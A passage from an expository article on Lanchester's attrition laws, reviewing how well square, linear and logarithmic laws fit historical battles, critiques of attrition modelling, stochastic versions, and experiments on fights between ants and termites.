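|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed fire at targets that are easy to find | b·B | a·A | 2 |
| Area fire at forces that close up as they shrink | b·B | a·A | 2 |
| One-to-one duels | b·min(A, B) | a·min(A, B) | 1 |
| Area fire into a fixed region, or aimed fire with slow search | b·A·B | a·A·B | 1 |
| Losses from a side's own exposure | b·A | a·B | 0 (logarithmic) |
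| Bracken's general form | b·B^p·A^q | a·A^p·B^q | 1 + p − q |
| Gradual crowding | b·(A/B)^s·B | a·(B/A)^s·A | 2 − 2s |
| Ambush, with A hidden and B in the open | b·A·B | a·A | 1 for A, 2 for B |
| Full saturation, with A far larger than B | b·B·A/A₀ | a·B | No single exponent |

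## Which law fits historical battles

Without a separate measurement of how effective each side's units were, their numbers at the start and end of a battle can't show which of these laws it followed. Suppose side A falls from 1,000 units to 800 and side B from 500 to 300. These figures fit the square law exactly if each B unit is 2.25 times as effective as an A unit, and the linear law exactly if the units are equally effective. They also fit the logarithmic law if a B unit is 0.44 times as effective as an A unit.

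The laws give different predictions if the fight continues. With A at 800 units and B at 300, A would next lose about 0.84 units for each unit B loses under the square law, 1 under the linear law and 1.17 under the logarithmic law. Daily records of numbers and losses can therefore distinguish between the laws even when the totals cannot, provided that the two sides' relative effectiveness stays the same from day to day. Such records are rare, and until the 1990s most tests relied on lists that gave only the totals for each battle, using many battles to compensate for the missing detail.

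### Comparisons across many battles

Pooling battles in this way assumes that everything except the size of the forces stayed the same, which Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) call an astounding assumption in *Putting the art before the force*. Osipov's 38 battles are an early example. He kept the square law for the smaller battles and proposed an exponent of 3/2 for the larger ones, because a large army's casualties seemed to grow with the square root of its own starting numbers. In Bracken's equations this means p = 1 and q = ½, which gives n = 3/2.

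Later comparisons produced lower exponents. Helmbold collected data on 92 land battles, then on another 83, and on the Battle of Britain. For each battle he calculated

(A₀² − A₁²) / (B₀² − B₁²)

where A₁ and B₁ are the numbers at the end. Under the square law this equals b/a. Hartley and Kruse plotted its logarithm against the logarithm of the starting ratio, A₀/B₀. If relative effectiveness has nothing to do with relative numbers, the slope of the line should be about 2 − n, which is 0 for the square law, 1 for the linear law and 2 for the logarithmic law. The combined data gave a slope of 1.5, significantly different from all three. This corresponds to an exponent of 0.5, at which doubling a force makes it only 1.4 times as strong.

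But relative effectiveness may well depend on relative numbers, because armies can avoid battles they expect to lose. Suppose the square law holds exactly and armies fight only when their strengths are equal. An army outnumbered two to one then fights only if its soldiers are four times as effective as the enemy's. Across all such battles, b/a equals (A₀/B₀)², so the slope is 2 and the logarithmic law appears to hold.

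Helmbold kept the square law and let relative effectiveness vary with the starting force ratio. With only totals available, his explanation fits the data as well as a different exponent does. Hartley and Kruse thought such a dependence unlikely. They argued that if an army lost a battle, trained for a year and fought again with the same numbers, its opponent's effectiveness would have no reason to rise to match. This is true of armies that fight regardless of their chances, but not necessarily of armies that avoid battle when their chances are poor.

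Hartley also estimated p and q from a range of battles. MacKay gives the results as p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, so n is 0.7. A side's losses then depend more on its own numbers than on the enemy's.

The largest comparison, Rubio-Campillo's *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016), uses simulation. It covers more than a thousand land battles fought between 1620 and 1905, divided into four periods. For each law and period, a program simulated the battles a million times, each time with a different guess at the average and spread of the two sides' relative effectiveness. Each simulated battle began with the historical armies and stopped when one side had suffered its recorded casualties. The square law produced none of the 500 runs closest to the historical record in any period, and none of the closest 50,000 either.

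The best model was a version of the logarithmic law in which both armies tire and their losses slow down. This result is hard to interpret, because fatigue that slows both sides equally should only prolong a battle. It should not change how many casualties one side has taken when the other reaches its recorded total. The model's lead over the plain logarithmic law may come from the size of the simulation's time steps. The square law's poor fit is more informative, and it agrees with an earlier analysis by Charles Allen, who found that the logarithmic law explained 1,080 battles better than either of Lanchester's laws. If longer-ranged weapons favour the square law, its fit should have improved relative to the linear law's over these three centuries, but the ranking of the models never changed.

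The same simulations suggest that individual quality became less important. In the best-fitting model, one side's soldiers were on average 2.4 times as effective as the other's in the seventeenth century, about 1.9 times in the next two periods and 1.6 times after 1861. Rubio-Campillo attributes this to armies adopting similar training and tactics.

### Iwo Jima

In 1954, J. H. Engel made the first test with daily data. He had American records of the number of US troops in action on each of the 36 days of fighting on Iwo Jima, a Japanese island that US forces invaded in February 1945. He had only two figures for Japanese troops, 21,500 at the start and roughly none at the end.

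Engel estimated a, the daily rate at which each American inflicted losses on the Japanese, by dividing total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American numbers. This gave 0.0106. He used it to calculate how many Japanese were left each day, then found b, the corresponding rate for the Japanese, from the American losses in the same way. Since b was 0.0544, a Japanese soldier, often firing from a cave or a concrete position, was about five times as effective as an American. Engel compared the calculated American numbers with the recorded ones by eye and thought the fit was good.

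Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima*, repeated the exercise with the other laws and measured fit with R², which is usually the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, with 1 for a perfect fit. R² was 0.994 for the square law, 0.941 for the logarithmic law and 0.903 for the linear law. When Stymfal let p and q vary, the best fit had p = 1.05 and q = 0, so n was 2.05, but a wide range of other exponents also gave an R² above 0.99.

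These scores make all the laws look more accurate than they are. They measure how closely the calculated number of Americans on the island rises and falls with the recorded number, and much of that movement comes from 19,000 reinforcements, which every model receives as an input. On Stymfal's data, the linear law scores no better than a model in which the Americans lose 580 troops every day, whatever the numbers on either side, which scores about 0.91.

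The square law fits better because it reproduces the decline in American losses as the Japanese force shrank. But nobody knows how fast that force shrank, so each model can assume whatever path gives the best fit between the known starting strength and the approximate final one. Stymfal expects that daily Japanese figures would change the results drastically. When he calculated b separately for each day, using Engel's calculated Japanese numbers, it varied widely and tended to fall over the 36 days, although the law assumes it is constant.

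Iwo Jima was also an unusual battle. The defenders fought to the death, neither side switched between attack and defence, and the fighting hardly paused. Stymfal warns that a model that fits Iwo Jima may not fit other battles.

### Inchon–Seoul and the Ardennes

The next test, on the Inchon–Seoul campaign of 1950 in the Korean War, shows how easily the square law can appear to fit. *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (Hartley and Helmbold, 1995) found that a single square-law battle with constant coefficients did not fit the data, but three successive battles did, with new coefficients every six or seven days. The data fitted just as well if casualties were constant within each of the three periods. Hartley and Helmbold concluded that the square law was neither proved nor disproved and that more battles were needed to decide.

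The first detailed daily data on both sides of a large campaign came from the Ardennes, where the Germans attacked the western Allies in the winter of 1944–45. Bracken used ten days of this data. He combined soldiers, tanks, armoured personnel carriers and artillery into one weighted total for each side, tried many combinations of p, q and the effectiveness coefficients, and kept the combination with the smallest squared errors. He also added a factor for the attacking side. The linear law fit best, with an advantage to the attacker.

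Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, extended the analysis to the whole campaign, added air sorties and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. Stymfal gives Fricker's best-fitting exponents as p = 0 and q = 3. Taken literally, they mean an army that doubles its numbers suffers eight times the losses, however many enemies it faces. The exponent n would then be −2, and a force would become weaker as it grew. A more plausible explanation is that large numbers of troops were present when the fighting was heaviest, so troop numbers rose with the intensity of the fighting.

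Hartley, using all 32 days of Ardennes data, found a mixture of the linear and logarithmic laws. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, attribute these disagreements to the many combinations of exponents that fit the campaign about equally well. Small differences in how a researcher prepares the data or searches for the best fit can therefore lead to a different law. None of the fits was good. Each of the three laws had an R² of around 0.3 with the weighted totals and below 0.1 with soldiers alone.

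### Kursk

The best data come from the Battle of Kursk in July 1943, when German forces attacked a large bulge in the Soviet front. The Dupuy Institute and the US Army's Center for Army Analysis used German and Russian archives to build a database covering 15 days of fighting on the southern side of the bulge, including which units were fighting each day.

Which side outnumbered the other at Kursk depends on which soldiers are counted. According to figures compiled from the database in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk* (Dinges, 2001), the Soviets had about 508,000 soldiers in combat units on 5 July and the Germans 301,000, a Soviet lead of 1.7 to 1. But the Soviet units that fought that day contained only 85,000 soldiers, against 248,000 on the German side, a German lead of 2.9 to 1.

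Which law seems to hold can also depend on which units are counted. When Dinges included all combat units, each side's losses rose with enemy strength, as the square law predicts. The correlations for units in contact with the enemy suggested the logarithmic law, and those for units actually fighting suggested the linear law.

All the models fitted best when Dinges counted only the units that fought. *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations* (Lucas and Dinges, 2004) reports an R² for these units' daily losses of 0.622 with the linear law, 0.535 with the logarithmic law and 0.289 with the square law. Without this restriction, Lucas and Turkes had found an R² of about 0.1 for each law.

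Lucas and Dinges then divided the battle into four phases. The Germans first attacked prepared defences, then hastily built ones, then defended against a counterattack and finally withdrew. With separate coefficients for each phase, R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. But a model that used only the average loss for each phase, without force sizes, also reached 0.8, so the Lanchester laws added little once the phase was known.

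The square law does even worse at forecasting. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on Kursk and Iwo Jima by repeatedly fitting it to the days already past and predicting the next. For the Americans on Iwo Jima, R² was between 0.57 and 0.93, depending on how many past days were used in the fit. For both armies at Kursk, R² was negative in every version, so the average daily loss would have been a better forecast. The paper's own model, which predicts each side's numbers from that side's past record alone, beat the square law in eight of nine comparisons.

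### Own numbers and ammunition

Pincombe and colleagues tested the laws on the Battle of Kursk by comparing the ratio of losses with the ratio of forces. As the Soviets' share of the forces rises, the number of Soviet soldiers lost for each German soldier lost should fall under the square law, stay the same under the linear law and rise under the logarithmic law. The loss ratio rose with the force ratio, with a correlation of 0.70. They took this as unequivocal support for the logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend on its own numbers.

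The four phases suggest another reading. By Dinges's figures, the Soviets lost 1.4 soldiers for each German lost on 5 July, when 85,000 of them held prepared defences. On 12 July they counterattacked near Prokhorovka with 253,000 and lost seven for each German lost. They had three times as many troops, but they had also left their defences. If an army commits the most troops on the days it attacks, and attacking brings heavier losses than defending, its losses will rise with its numbers even if the numbers themselves have no effect.

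Pincombe and colleagues also multiplied the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day by the number of Soviet soldiers in the fighting. This product had a correlation of 0.89 with Soviet losses, much as one would expect from area fire. But from the fourth day on, the amount the Germans fired had no relation to the number of German soldiers present.

This finding helps explain why the laws fit so badly. The models of aimed fire and area fire both assume that doubling the number of soldiers doubles the number of shots. At Kursk, the number of shots seems to have mattered, but the number of soldiers didn't predict it. Likewise, the number of AI instances a side runs could be a poor guide to how many attacks it makes if the instances spend much of their time waiting for access or targets.

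### Forces matched to threats

L. R. Speight raised a more general objection to tests of this kind in 2002. Commanders estimate what a mission will require and send more troops where they expect more resistance, so the numbers on the two sides rise and fall together. At Kursk the correlation between them was 0.6. A side's own numbers could then predict its losses simply because they reflect the danger its commander foresaw, and the logarithmic law would appear to hold even though the enemy caused all the losses.

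Pincombe and colleagues accept that commanders match their forces to the enemy's, but they doubt that this could produce their result. If enemy numbers drove losses, a side's own numbers would be only a proxy for enemy numbers and should predict losses less well. They think the logarithmic law could fit best by accident only if the true process were a mixture of the linear and square laws.

Their answer depends on a head count being a good measure of the threat, and the ammunition figures suggest that it isn't. Suppose a commander learns that the enemy has moved heavy guns and a large stock of shells behind one part of the front, and doubles the troops there. The commander's losses and troop numbers both rise, while the number of enemy soldiers stays the same. The commander's troop numbers would then predict those losses better than enemy numbers would, even though the enemy's guns caused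 them. Speight's objection therefore stands, and it weakens the case for the logarithmic law as well as the case against the square law. To remove the problem, someone would have to set the numbers on each side without regard to the expected losses, which nobody can do with armies.

### The Battle of Britain

*Lanchester models and the battle of Britain* (Johnson and MacKay, 2011) fits formulas to daily figures for flights and losses from 14 August to 30 October 1940. In the best fit, British losses rose with the number of German flights to the power of 1.2, and German losses rose with the same number to the power of 0.9. Neither formula included the number of British flights.

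British losses thus depended on enemy numbers, roughly as in the square law, while German losses depended on the Germans' own numbers, roughly as in the logarithmic law. One possible reason is that the Germans decided when to attack and with how many aircraft, so the size of their raids determined how much fighting took place. As at Kursk, the battle had distinct phases, and losses as a proportion of flights were much lower after 15 September.

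The ratio of British to German losses did not depend significantly on the ratio of their numbers, which is consistent with the linear law. During the battle, British commanders argued about whether to gather their fighters into large formations, known as Big Wings, before attacking. Under the square law, these formations should have improved the exchange of losses. The daily totals show no such benefit, but they don't record how many aircraft met in each engagement, which is what the commanders were arguing about.

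### A failed law or the wrong battles

These estimates of n vary widely. From the same Kursk data, Dinges obtained 2.2 with Bracken's search method and about −0.1 with a regression.

| Data | Source of the estimate | p | q | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger battles of the 19th and 20th centuries | Osipov | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Land battles and the Battle of Britain, totals only | Hartley and Kruse | – | – | 0.5 |
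| A range of battles | Hartley | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Iwo Jima, daily | Stymfal | 1.05 | 0 | 2.05 |
| Ardennes, daily | Fricker | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Kursk, units fighting, search | Dinges | 1.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Kursk, units fighting, regression | Dinges | 0.57 | 1.69 | −0.12 |

MacKay concludes that the general model is of little use for predicting a particular battle, because the published exponents vary. Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute and managed the projects that built the Ardennes and Kursk databases, goes further in the institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed*. He lists nine tests since 1975, none of which established the square law or, in his view, the linear law. He adds that no test on real combat data has shown that Lanchester's equations apply to fighting on land, and he considers the question closed.

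Lawrence describes the nine tests as separate and independent, but seven of them used data from the Ardennes, Kursk or both. The tests are therefore strong evidence about those two campaigns but weaker evidence about land warfare in general. Engel's study of Iwo Jima, which predates the tests on Lawrence's list, remains the best case for the square law, even though it lacks half the data.

MacKay suggested in 2005 that the fits are poor because people in the constant mêlée the model assumes are unlikely to keep accurate daily records. Where good records exist, they probably describe a series of small engagements instead of one continuous battle. Iwo Jima is consistent with this explanation, since it came closest to the model's conditions and left daily figures for only one side. On this explanation, the poor fit at Kursk is not evidence against the square law, but the law would not help predict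 a campaign like Kursk either.

Bracken expected the square law to hold where both sides concentrate their forces, and the linear law to hold where a campaign consists of many small engagements and the larger army doesn't usually outnumber its opponent locally. If extra troops lead to more skirmishes instead of larger ones, they increase a side's strength only in proportion to their number, even if each skirmish follows the square law. An exponent estimated from a whole campaign may therefore be wrong for the individual fights within it.

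## Objections to treating battle as attrition

When an equation fits a battle poorly, the mismatch doesn't show which assumption is wrong. Since the 1980s, critics have challenged particular assumptions, and some of their objections cast more doubt than others on the idea that strength depends on effectiveness and numbers.

### Withdrawal

In *The Calculus of Conventional War* (1985), Joshua Epstein argued that Lanchester's equations give a fundamentally implausible picture of combat. Fowler summarizes his argument as three objections. First, an army that is losing too many soldiers can fall back to slow its losses, but the equations leave this out. Second, for the same reason, they can't represent a defender giving up ground to gain time. Third, under the square law an army facing twice its own numbers must be four times as effective to hold out, and Epstein thought the historical record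 did not support this.

Epstein's alternative follows an attacker, A, and a defender, B, from day to day. *Epstein’s Adaptive Model of War*, a set of lecture notes, explains a version that Epstein published in 1997. Each side has a threshold, the fraction of its force that it is willing to lose in a day. Let x be the fraction the attacker lost yesterday and x* its threshold, with y and y* for the defender. The attacker sets a pressure P, the fraction of its own force it would lose in a day if the defender stood still, and adjusts it daily:

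P today = P yesterday · (1 − x)/(1 − x*)

Pressure therefore rises after a day of tolerable losses and falls after a day of intolerable ones. The defender stays in place as long as y is no higher than y*. Otherwise it withdraws at a speed W, which moves towards a maximum M:

M − W today = (M − W yesterday) · (1 − y)/(1 − y*)

Withdrawal reduces contact, so the attacker loses only P·(1 − W/M) of its force that day. The number of defenders lost is the number of attackers lost divided by an exchange ratio.

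In the notes' examples, each side starts with 500,000 units, and the attacker loses 1.1 units for every unit the defender loses. If the attacker tolerates losses of 60 per cent a day, the defender tolerates 30 per cent, and the attacker's starting pressure is 10 per cent, about 18,000 attackers and 62,000 defenders remain after six days. If both tolerate only 10 per cent, about 191,000 attackers and 219,000 defenders remain, even though the starting pressure is higher, at 20 per cent.

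Tolerance for losses greatly affects the pace of the fighting but not the exchange ratio. In both runs the attacker loses 1.1 units for each unit the defender loses throughout, so the state equation of the linear law holds. Epstein also allows the exchange ratio to depend on numbers, and if it is proportional to B/A, the model approximately follows the square law. Adding withdrawal therefore doesn't change the exponent on numbers. In this model, a retreating side gains time but not a better exchange ratio, so retreat helps only if the extra time is useful, for example because reinforcements are on the way.

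Fowler replies that Lanchester's theory describes attrition and was never a general theory of combat. A modeller can add retreat by making effectiveness the product of a unit's rate of fire, the chance that a shot kills and the chance that shooter and target can see each other. If the defenders fall back faster than the attackers advance, they eventually pass out of sight, a and b drop to zero and the losses stop. But the modeller has to decide when the retreat begins, whereas in Epstein's model losses trigger it. Fowler objects that Epstein's model offers no way to calculate its loss rates from the properties of the weapons.

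The complaint about diminishing returns is harder to answer. Fowler concedes that a larger army will have trouble keeping all its units in the fight. That supports an exponent below 2, as in the models of crowding.

### Tactics

The political scientist Stephen Biddle made a broader objection in *Military Power* (2004). He divided theories of victory into those based on numbers, technology and force employment, meaning how armies use what they have. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) places Lanchester models among the technological theories and says modellers tend to leave force employment out or hold it constant because they think nobody can measure its effects.

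Biddle argues that since about 1900 firepower has been so lethal that large groups of troops cannot survive moving through open ground. Armies can escape most of this firepower by using what Biddle calls the modern system, in which they use cover and concealment, disperse into small units that move independently, suppress the enemy's fire, and combine infantry, tanks and artillery. On this view, an army that can't do these things will lose its extra soldiers before they make a difference.

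To test the theory, Biddle chose three battles that seemed to favour explanations based on numbers or technology: the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, the failed British breakout in Normandy in July 1944 and the defeat of Iraq in 1991. According to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of the book, force employment explained all three better than its rivals, and it also did better against statistical data and in computer simulation experiments. Biddle also cites forecasts of American losses made before the 1991 war. The closest was more than twice the actual figure, and most were more than ten times too high.

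The Iraqi case is weaker than the other two. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), Biddle accepts that the coalition would probably have won in 1991 because of its technology, whatever tactics the two sides used. *On the Production of Victory* (2002), a statistical study of battles between 1600 and 1973, found that superior numbers remained crucial throughout. Biddle also concedes that forecasts based on force employment have a poor record, so the theory is better supported as an explanation of past battles than as a way to predict new ones.

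An attrition model can represent tactics, but only through its coefficients and its exponent. Suppose 2,000 A units meet 1,000 B units of equal quality in the open. Under the square law, A wins with 1,732 units left. If B's units take cover and this cuts A's effectiveness to a fifth, B wins with 447 left. Dispersion can also turn aimed fire into area fire, which lowers the exponent n. Biddle's objection is therefore strongest against anyone who estimates a and b from a list of weapons and assumes that these coefficients and the law will stay the same whatever the enemy does.

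### Scores for whole armies

Cold War analysts comparing NATO and the Warsaw Pact did much of what Biddle objects to. They gave each army a score based largely on its tanks and other major weapons, adjusted it for quality or terrain, and sometimes put the result into Lanchester's equations. In their 1987 articles, Lepingwell and Homer-Dixon warned that using the laws this way easily leads to contradictions, because Lanchester meant A and B to be counts of men or machines. For example, if analysts raised NATO's score because its troops held prepared positions, that bonus would be squared along with the numbers. NATO could then look safe even when the square law, used as Lanchester intended, predicted its defeat.

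Paul Davis resolves this contradiction in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat* (1995) by leaving the counts alone and putting quality into the coefficients. Models that keep adjusted scores must calibrate them to give the same answer and must track the unadjusted numbers separately. His remedy doesn't determine how much a hill or a minefield is worth, which remains a matter of expert judgement in the scoring methods he describes.

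### Many battles in one equation

Davis, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, raised the separate problem of whether the square law holds for a whole front if it holds exactly in each of several sectors along it.

Davis examined this using the 3:1 rule, an old maxim that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to break even against prepared positions. Breaking even here means both sides lose the same fraction of their force per day. Under the square law, the attacker loses a fraction b·B/A and the defender loses a·A/B. These are equal when a·A² = b·B², so the 3:1 rule implies that a defending unit is nine times as effective as an attacking one.

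If both sides spread their forces evenly, the whole front also follows the square law, and the attacker still needs a three-to-one advantage to break even. But attackers usually concentrate their forces. For example, 500 defenders might be spread evenly over five sectors. The attacker keeps 67 units in each of four sectors, where little fighting takes place, and sends 550 against the 100 defenders in the fifth. Each day the attacker loses 900a of its 818 units and the defender loses 550a of its 500. These fractions are equal, so the attacker breaks even with an overall advantage of only 1.6 to 1.

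Davis finds break-even ratios between about 1.2 and 2.1, depending on how narrowly the attacker concentrates, how many units each side holds in reserve and how well the defender guesses where the attack will come. In mobile fighting, where defenders have no special advantage, the ratio falls to 0.8 or 0.9, so an attacker can break even while outnumbered. Analysts in the 1980s put the Warsaw Pact's advantage in central Europe at between 1.5 and 2.2. Davis thinks this overlap explains why they argued so bitterly about whether NATO could hold.

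In all these cases the front still obeys the square law in form, but its coefficients depend on the generals' plans as well as on the fighting in each sector. If the defender moves troops to the threatened sector during the battle, the coefficients also change over time, and in general no equation with constant coefficients describes the whole front. The time reinforcement takes, compared with the length of the battle, then matters. Troops within one sector may be able to regroup between engagements, so a rule that holds for a battalion may also hold for a division. Moving troops between distant sectors can take much longer than the battle lasts, so the rule may fail for a whole theatre. Similarly, measuring effectiveness in one kind of fight, such as between AI instances on a single network, would not by itself give the right coefficient for a conflict spread over many networks.

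### Chance

Drawing on detailed German simulations, Davis points out that a break-even ratio means something closer to an even chance of winning or losing than to a stalemate. Lanchester's equations don't capture this because they replace random losses with averages.

Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, work with a version of the square law in which units fall one at a time. The next unit to fall belongs to A with probability

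b·B / (a·A + b·B)

and otherwise to B. In a fight between 12 units and 10 of equal quality, the ordinary square law predicts that the 12 will win with between six and seven left. In the random version they win only 77 per cent of the time. Kearney and Martin also give an example in which six units face five that are twice as effective. The six should lose, since their strength is 36 against 50, but they win about 31 per cent of the time.

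When the larger force loses, it is usually because of bad luck early on. If 12 units fight 10, the larger side has about an 11 per cent chance of taking the first three losses, which leaves 9 against 10. The side that started smaller then outnumbers its opponent, and the square law favours it.

Luck matters much less in large battles between unequal forces. Kearney and Martin give an approximation for the chance that A wins. It is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than

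θ = (√3/2) · (a·A² − b·B²) / √(a²·A³ + b²·B³)

Multiplying both forces by ten multiplies θ by about 3.2, so a force of 120 beats a force of 100 about 99 per cent of the time, even though the ratio is the same as in the smaller fight. When the forces are nearly equal, chance still decides the winner at any scale. Under the ordinary equations, two equal forces of 10,000 wear each other down together indefinitely. In the random version, a fight to the finish leaves the winner with about 1,050 units on average.

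A numerical advantage is less reliable, as well as less valuable, under the linear law than under the square law. If the fight consists of duels between units of equal quality, each side is equally likely to win each duel, and an early lead doesn't improve its odds in the next one. A force of 12 then beats a force of 10 about 67 per cent of the time, and a force of 120 beats a force of 100 about 91 per cent of the time.

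All these figures depend on the assumption that each loss is a separate event. If a single event can remove half a force, a large army is as exposed to luck as a small one. The outcome also depends on when each side gives up. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* adds random noise to the square law by another method and finds that whether the 3:1 rule holds depends mainly on the two sides' relative effectiveness and their tolerance for losses.

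### The case for simple models

Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, think much of this criticism is misdirected. The US Department of Defense studies war with computer simulations, which may use a Lanchester equation to calculate losses over a short interval but then update its coefficients as terrain, tactics and defences change. In their view, equations with constant coefficients are useful mainly in classrooms and theoretical papers, where they can show, for example, the advantage of concentrating forces.

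Davis and colleagues also reject the argument that the equations must fail whenever their usual assumptions do. Teachers often derive the ideal gas law by imagining molecules as billiard balls, but the law doesn't require molecules to be billiard balls. Similarly, many different small actions in battle might average out to a simple law of losses. The analogy shows that this is possible, but physicists have tested the gas law, whereas nobody has established when the averaging works in battle. Davis and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the averaging clearly fails when one side can consistently fire from beyond the other's range.

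Two large RAND simulations that Davis describes imply a numbers exponent of about 1.6, between the linear and square laws. In these models, the fraction of its force that the attacker loses varies as the force ratio A/B to the power −0.93, and the fraction the defender loses varies as A/B to the power 0.64. Dividing the second by the first gives the exponent of 1.6. RAND based these figures on loose fits to historical data and approximate theoretical arguments.

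Analysts can also fit an attrition equation to the output of a detailed simulation. Das, Sati and Gupta (2026), in *Aggregate Combat Modeling Using High-Resolution Simulation*, do this for a battle in which a squadron of tanks meets half a squadron, supported by infantry and armoured vehicles. Their simulation represents individual soldiers and weapons, and models whether each can see, hit and kill its targets. They run it repeatedly, record when each casualty occurs and use these times to estimate a and b in equations of the form

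dA/dt = −b·B·[1 − (1 − p)^A]

where p is the chance that a shooter can see and has located a given target. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one target is available. As with slow searches, the equation is close to the square law while targets are plentiful and to the linear law when few can be found.

Once fitted, such an equation can replace the slower simulation. But it also reproduces any mistakes in the simulation, so a good fit is evidence about the simulation and only indirectly about war.

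Simple models also make it easier to identify what causes a result, as Davis's own study demonstrates. Because the square law is easy to solve, Davis could show that the attacker's plan and the speed of reinforcement cut the break-even ratio roughly in half. In a simulation with hundreds of variables, it would have been much harder to tell which ones caused the reduction.

### Fear and other human limits

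Human soldiers who are frightened or demoralized may flee long before the enemy could kill them, and tired ones shoot less often and less accurately. In an attrition model, fear would raise a side's breakpoint and fatigue would lower its effectiveness over time. Many armies also fail to adopt the modern system, Biddle thinks, because it is complex and demands painful political and social compromises.

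Machines don't feel fear, but Epstein's objection still applies to them if whoever controls them would rather withdraw than lose them. The other objections don't depend on human weakness either. Any force can hide or scatter, an analyst can square a robot's quality just as they can a tank's, and chance affects every small fight.

A force that never tires or surrenders would at least fight to the finish, as Lanchester's equations assume and as the Japanese garrison on Iwo Jima nearly did. But a person or program would still have to decide how to divide the force among separate battles, and the equations take that decision as given.

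## Fights between animal groups

Experiments on ants and termites avoid many of the problems with battle data. A researcher can choose how many insects fight on each side, repeat the fight with the same numbers and count every death. No commander sends extra troops to the more dangerous places, and the losing side can't retreat from a closed dish.

The biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge proposed in 1993 that Lanchester's laws could explain how ants fight. On open ground, several ants can attack one opponent at once, so the square law should hold and large numbers should give an advantage. In tunnels and other tight places, ants have to fight one at a time, so the linear law should hold and a colony can do well with fewer, stronger fighters.

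Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003), in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals*, list patterns that biologists have explained by the square law. Army ants overwhelm larger prey with masses of small workers, and invasive ants tend to be smaller than their non-invasive relatives. Whitehouse and Jaffe, in *Ant wars*, found that leaf-cutting ants sent many large soldiers against a simulated vertebrate but small workers against other ants. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons thought this evidence weak. To their knowledge, nobody had checked whether the laws predicted deaths in animal fights, and all the patterns had other possible explanations. For example, many pressures besides war shape worker size, and in some species the larger workers are the most likely to fight.

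### Self-defence and crowding

Lanchester had in mind weapons that protect their owners only by killing the enemy first. Ants grapple, bite and sting at close quarters, so a stronger ant is probably both better at killing and harder to kill. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons allow for this with a second exponent, λ. The lecture notes *Fights Among Ants and Other Social Animals* set out their equations, which in the present notation are

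dA/dt = −b·a^(1−λ)·B·A^(2−n)

dB/dt = −a·b^(1−λ)·A·B^(2−n)

Here a and b measure fighting ability, because the rate at which a unit kills now depends on its opponent's ability as well as its own. Dividing and integrating gives

a^λ·Aⁿ − b^λ·Bⁿ = constant

so A wins if a/b is greater than (B₀/A₀)^(n/λ). Lanchester's laws have λ = 1. If λ is 2, a side's own ability affects its losses as much as the enemy's ability does. Under the square law, a side outnumbered two to one then needs fighters twice as good as the enemy's instead of four times as good. In the battle of 2,000 units against 1,000 that are three times as good, the smaller side would win with about 745 survivors. Self-defence leaves n unchanged, but it raises the value of quality and so lowers the relative weight of numbers.

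Crowding does reduce the effect of numbers directly. Two ants may kill an opponent much faster than one can, but a tenth attacker adds little when nine have already taken hold. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons represent this by making each A unit's risk of death proportional to

(B/A) / (R + B/A)

where R is the ratio of attackers to defenders at which the attackers kill at half their maximum rate. With R = 3 and λ = 1, a side outnumbered two to one needs fighters 2.8 times as good, equivalent to an exponent of about 1.5. A side outnumbered ten to one needs fighters about 24 times as good, where the square law would require 100 times. If λ is 2 as well, the side outnumbered two to one needs fighters only 1.7 times as good, and quality counts for more than numbers even though the larger side can gang up.

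To measure n, Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons suggest drawing ants of fixed sizes from the same two colonies and pitting them against each other at different starting ratios. If A₁ and B₁ are the survivors, the right value of n is the one that keeps

(A₀ⁿ − A₁ⁿ) / (B₀ⁿ − B₁ⁿ)

closest to constant. Helmbold compared the same quantity across historical battles with n = 2, but he had no way to hold the soldiers' quality fixed.

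They also propose comparing short fights with long ones to help test the mechanism. When 40 ants fight 10 of equal quality under the square law, the smaller side at first loses four ants for each one it kills. Over the whole fight it loses about eight for each one, because the imbalance grows as its numbers fall. If ants instead fight better in pairs, for instance because one holds an opponent while the other bites, the ratio could be about eight to one from the first death.

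### Counting deaths in a dish

In 2005, Plowes and Adams tested the square law against deaths in battles between fire ants. *Fight the power* (Johnson and MacKay, 2015) cites their study among the animal experiments in which the linear law sometimes fitted better. *Applying Lanchester's laws to the interspecific competition of coral reef fish* (Černý, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports that the best-fitting exponent was neither 1 nor 2, and that the ants' readiness to attack seemed to matter most to how well they fought.

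In *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (2022), Clifton, Lewis and colleagues collected termites from six colonies in Costa Rica and grouped the colonies into three pairs. They used only workers, which fight with their jaws. The soldiers shoot a sticky substance that works better on ants and vertebrates than on other termites. The researchers painted the workers' abdomens to mark their colony, then put 50 at a time into a small dish, in ratios of 40 to 10, 25 to 25 and 10 to 40. They ran each ratio three times for each pair of colonies, for a total of 27 battles. In control dishes without enemies, no more than two termites died in 12 hours.

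If all the termites were equally good fighters, the square law predicts that 40 of them would lose one or two in destroying 10, while the linear law predicts that they would lose 10. The larger side had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts. Videos of the battles did not support Lanchester's mechanism either. Each termite was instead better at killing when nestmates were present.

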